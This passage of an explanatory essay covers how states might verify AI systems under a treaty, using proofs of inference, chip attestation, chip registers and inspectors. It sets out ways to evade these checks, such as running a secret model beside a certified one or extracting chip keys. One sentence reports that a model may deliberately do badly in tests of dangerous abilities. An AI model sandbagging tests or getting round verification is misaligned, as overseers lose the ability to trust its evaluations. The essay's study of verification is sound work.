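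In November 2026 Anthropic, with researchers from several universities and companies, released a far faster system called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment can be used for about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

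Two other systems from the same month made different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply but does not hide the weights, and Solberg warns that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 such proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves a model in the form companies normally run, but checks only random samples of the computation.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
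|---|---|---|---|
| Largest complete test | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | 32 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
| Time to prove | About 9 seconds per request of 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds for one proof |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes by design, but the secrecy proof for the fast version is unfinished |
| Proves the model as normally served | No, a version in whole numbers | No, a version in whole numbers | Yes |
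| Coverage of the reply | One token by default | Every token | Random samples |

Each of these figures comes from one graphics processor. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model, and Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times across published systems. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents at public prices.

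The whole-number versions are needed because a proof requires a calculation with exactly one right answer, and ordinary AI chips round fractions in ways that depend on the order of the arithmetic. Solberg found that the whole-number model picked the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. A treaty could require the declaring state to run the whole-number version, which would remove the discrepancy but reduce quality somewhat. The safety certificate would have to use the same rounded weights, or the two commitments would not match.

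FlashProve-Next avoids that change but leaves more room for cheating. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a company that saves money by substituting a cheaper model, which affects most of the reply, but a state might want to change only one word in a targeting recommendation. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much proving work. Even then, 691 samples of a 1,000-token reply would miss a single false token about half the time. The cheating state could also retry until the samples missed the false token, unless the checking state chose the samples after the reply was fixed.

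Some lighter methods fail for a different reason. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that takes milliseconds but reveals some of the model's weights to the verifier. That might be acceptable to a customer checking an open model, but a rival could collect more of a secret model's weights with each proof.

At FlashProve's prices, a state could prove only a random sample of a busy system's replies. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7 to 9 per cent to the computing bill. If another model had written 1 per cent of 10 million replies, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If that model had written only 100, the chance of catching one would be about 10 per cent.

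### The wrong model with a valid proof

Song states that the proof shows that the prover has a correct computation, not which chip did the work. A cheating company gains nothing from this, because producing the correct computation afterwards costs at least as much as running the advertised model. A government has other aims and could easily afford to run both models. It could plan an operation with a secret model, run the certified one alongside, and send its rival valid proofs of the certified model's replies.

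If the proof also hides the prompt, the state doesn't even need different replies. It could have the secret model write a text and then ask the certified model to repeat it word for word, and the resulting proof would be valid.

The proof therefore has to be checked before the output takes effect. A gatekeeper could refuse any instruction that arrived without a valid proof, so only the certified model could act. Today's systems are too slow to do this for a grid controller that acts every few seconds, since FlashProve takes 17 seconds to check a proof and more than three minutes to produce a batch. They would be fast enough for an order that takes a day to prepare. The checking state would still need evidence that the gatekeeper was in place.

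FlashProve also has the gap between proof and program that seL4's developers described. Its team used Lean to prove the protocol's security and to write a slow checker, which accepts only what the security theorem covers. A faster checker in another language is meant for daily use, and it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. A state verifying a treaty has time to use the slow checker.

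FlashProve can tie an output to a committed model, but nobody can yet supply a safety certificate for a model of that size.

### Hardware that vouches for itself

The third way relies on the chip to report what it is running, a process called attestation.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only approved system software.
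3. That software computes a fingerprint of the weights and code it is about to run.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint, together with a random number that the checking state has just sent, so that the owner can't reuse an old answer.
5. The checking state verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one agreed for the certified system.

Attestation takes little extra computation and doesn't change the model. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would be one to four years before attestation could prove that the same model was trained, tested and deployed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers that May, reports that current versions are still typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

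The checking state has to trust whoever designed the chip, whoever made it and whoever keeps the keys. To check an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, China has to trust an American company that is subject to American law, and the United States has the same problem with a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips. Putting American chips in the Chinese data centre would solve this problem for the United States, but China would then hold the chips and have a reason to break them open. It would also have to let foreign hardware inspect its secrets.

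Such chips have a poor security record even when the attacker isn't a state. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break Intel's security module, which had a high security certification. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products of this type. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon itself, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The workshop's summary concludes that attestation from inside a data centre that an adversary controls is probably not enough on its own.

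Baker and colleagues propose instead putting the trusted part in a separate device. Both sides would examine its design, scan random copies and attach it to existing chips. The devices could record samples of the traffic between chips, and the checking state could rerun those samples on its own computers, in a room guarded by the declaring state. Only a short verdict would leave the room, much as an information barrier gives an inspector only a pass or a fail for a warhead. Rerunning the calculation takes about as much computation as doing it once, far less than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires bringing the weights into the room.

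A MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), describes a system along these lines, meant to fit existing data centres. A forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, raises a problem that better cryptography cannot solve. A fingerprint mismatch could come from evasion, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. A state that expects its rival to accept a bug or a cosmic ray as an excuse has less to fear from being caught. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how many mismatches to treat as accidental.

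Attestation looks more promising for a gatekeeper. The certified program is small and could run on a simple chip that does nothing else, and security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues thought such dedicated hardware is easier to secure. Two governments could design the chip together and make it in an old factory. They could then leave the AI chips next to it unexamined.

| Link | What it needs | What the checking state must trust | How a state could get round it |
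|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed commitment | A few minutes of computing | Whoever runs the comparison | Load other weights afterwards |
| Proof of each output | 40 to 100 times the computing of the output itself | The mathematics and its own checker | Act on a different model's output |
| Attestation | Chips with suitable security features | The chip's designer, maker and key-holders, and that nobody has tampered with it | Extract the chip's key |

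### Systems that nobody declared

None of these links helps with systems the state does not declare. A certificate begins with a commitment the state chose to publish, and no calculation on that commitment can reveal whether the state has other weights on another computer. Evidence about undeclared systems has to come from something hard to hide.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than searching for data centres. A cluster of 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, and about 500 data centres in the world already have capacity for more than 10 megawatts. Several hidden clusters of that size could train a model together. Chips also do about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, so in five years the same computing would need about 0.6 megawatts. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so they are much easier to find than data centres.

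Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory and then visit a random sample. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips on the register and has moved 5,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips chosen at random, the chance that all of them are where they should be is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Security cameras could show that the chips don't leave between visits.

Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A state would not have to let inspectors in, but the method, like attestation, depends on the chip's secret key. Someone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the right place.

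The register would not cover chips a state bought before tracking began, or chips from a hidden factory. Baker and colleagues discuss the more drastic measure of making chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a licence. A hidden data centre would then be useless. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

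Proofs work best on small networks and simple control programs, which chip tracking is poorly suited to find. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, partly because smaller ones would fall within the margin of error. An uncertified copy of PANDA's largest network, for example, could run on a laptop. The checking state would have almost no technical means of finding an undeclared system of the kind that is easiest to certify.

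It would have to rely on spies or on people such as an engineer who reports the second patrol-boat controller. Scher and Thiergart also mention watching for the effects of AI systems, though they doubt this would reveal secret use in AI research or cyberattacks.

### Whether inspectors would make certificates unnecessary

Scher and Thiergart write that greater access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could read the code, watch the safety tests and count the chips. Certificates cannot show that the certified system is the one running, and inspectors have to visit anyway. A sceptic could conclude that they might as well examine the system itself and do without the certificate.

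This is a strong objection to the cryptography but a weaker one to proofs as such. An inspector with the weights could run CROWN on them and would not need PANDA's secret proof. But an inspector learns very little from looking at millions of weights, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer, or the model itself, may deliberately cause poor results in a test of dangerous abilities. An inspector with full access would therefore still want a proof of a narrow property where one exists.

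Certificates reduce what a state has to show inspectors. This could help answer the usual objection that states will refuse access, as they have in other fields where inspection threatened trade or military secrets. Instead of examining the weights, the code and the test results, an inspector would need to see only that a particular machine holds the committed weights, or that a particular gatekeeper sits between the AI and the power station. The owner could cover the screens and escort the inspector out afterwards.

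A certificate would reduce only what the owner must reveal about the model. Inspectors would still have to enter the building, check the wiring for a second path around the gatekeeper, and count the chips. This may be acceptable for a power station, and the certificate would then let the owner keep its most valuable secrets. But a military command centre's location and layout may be more sensitive than the weights of any network inside it. A government that refuses visits there has no reason to offer a certificate, and its rival would have little reason to rely on one.
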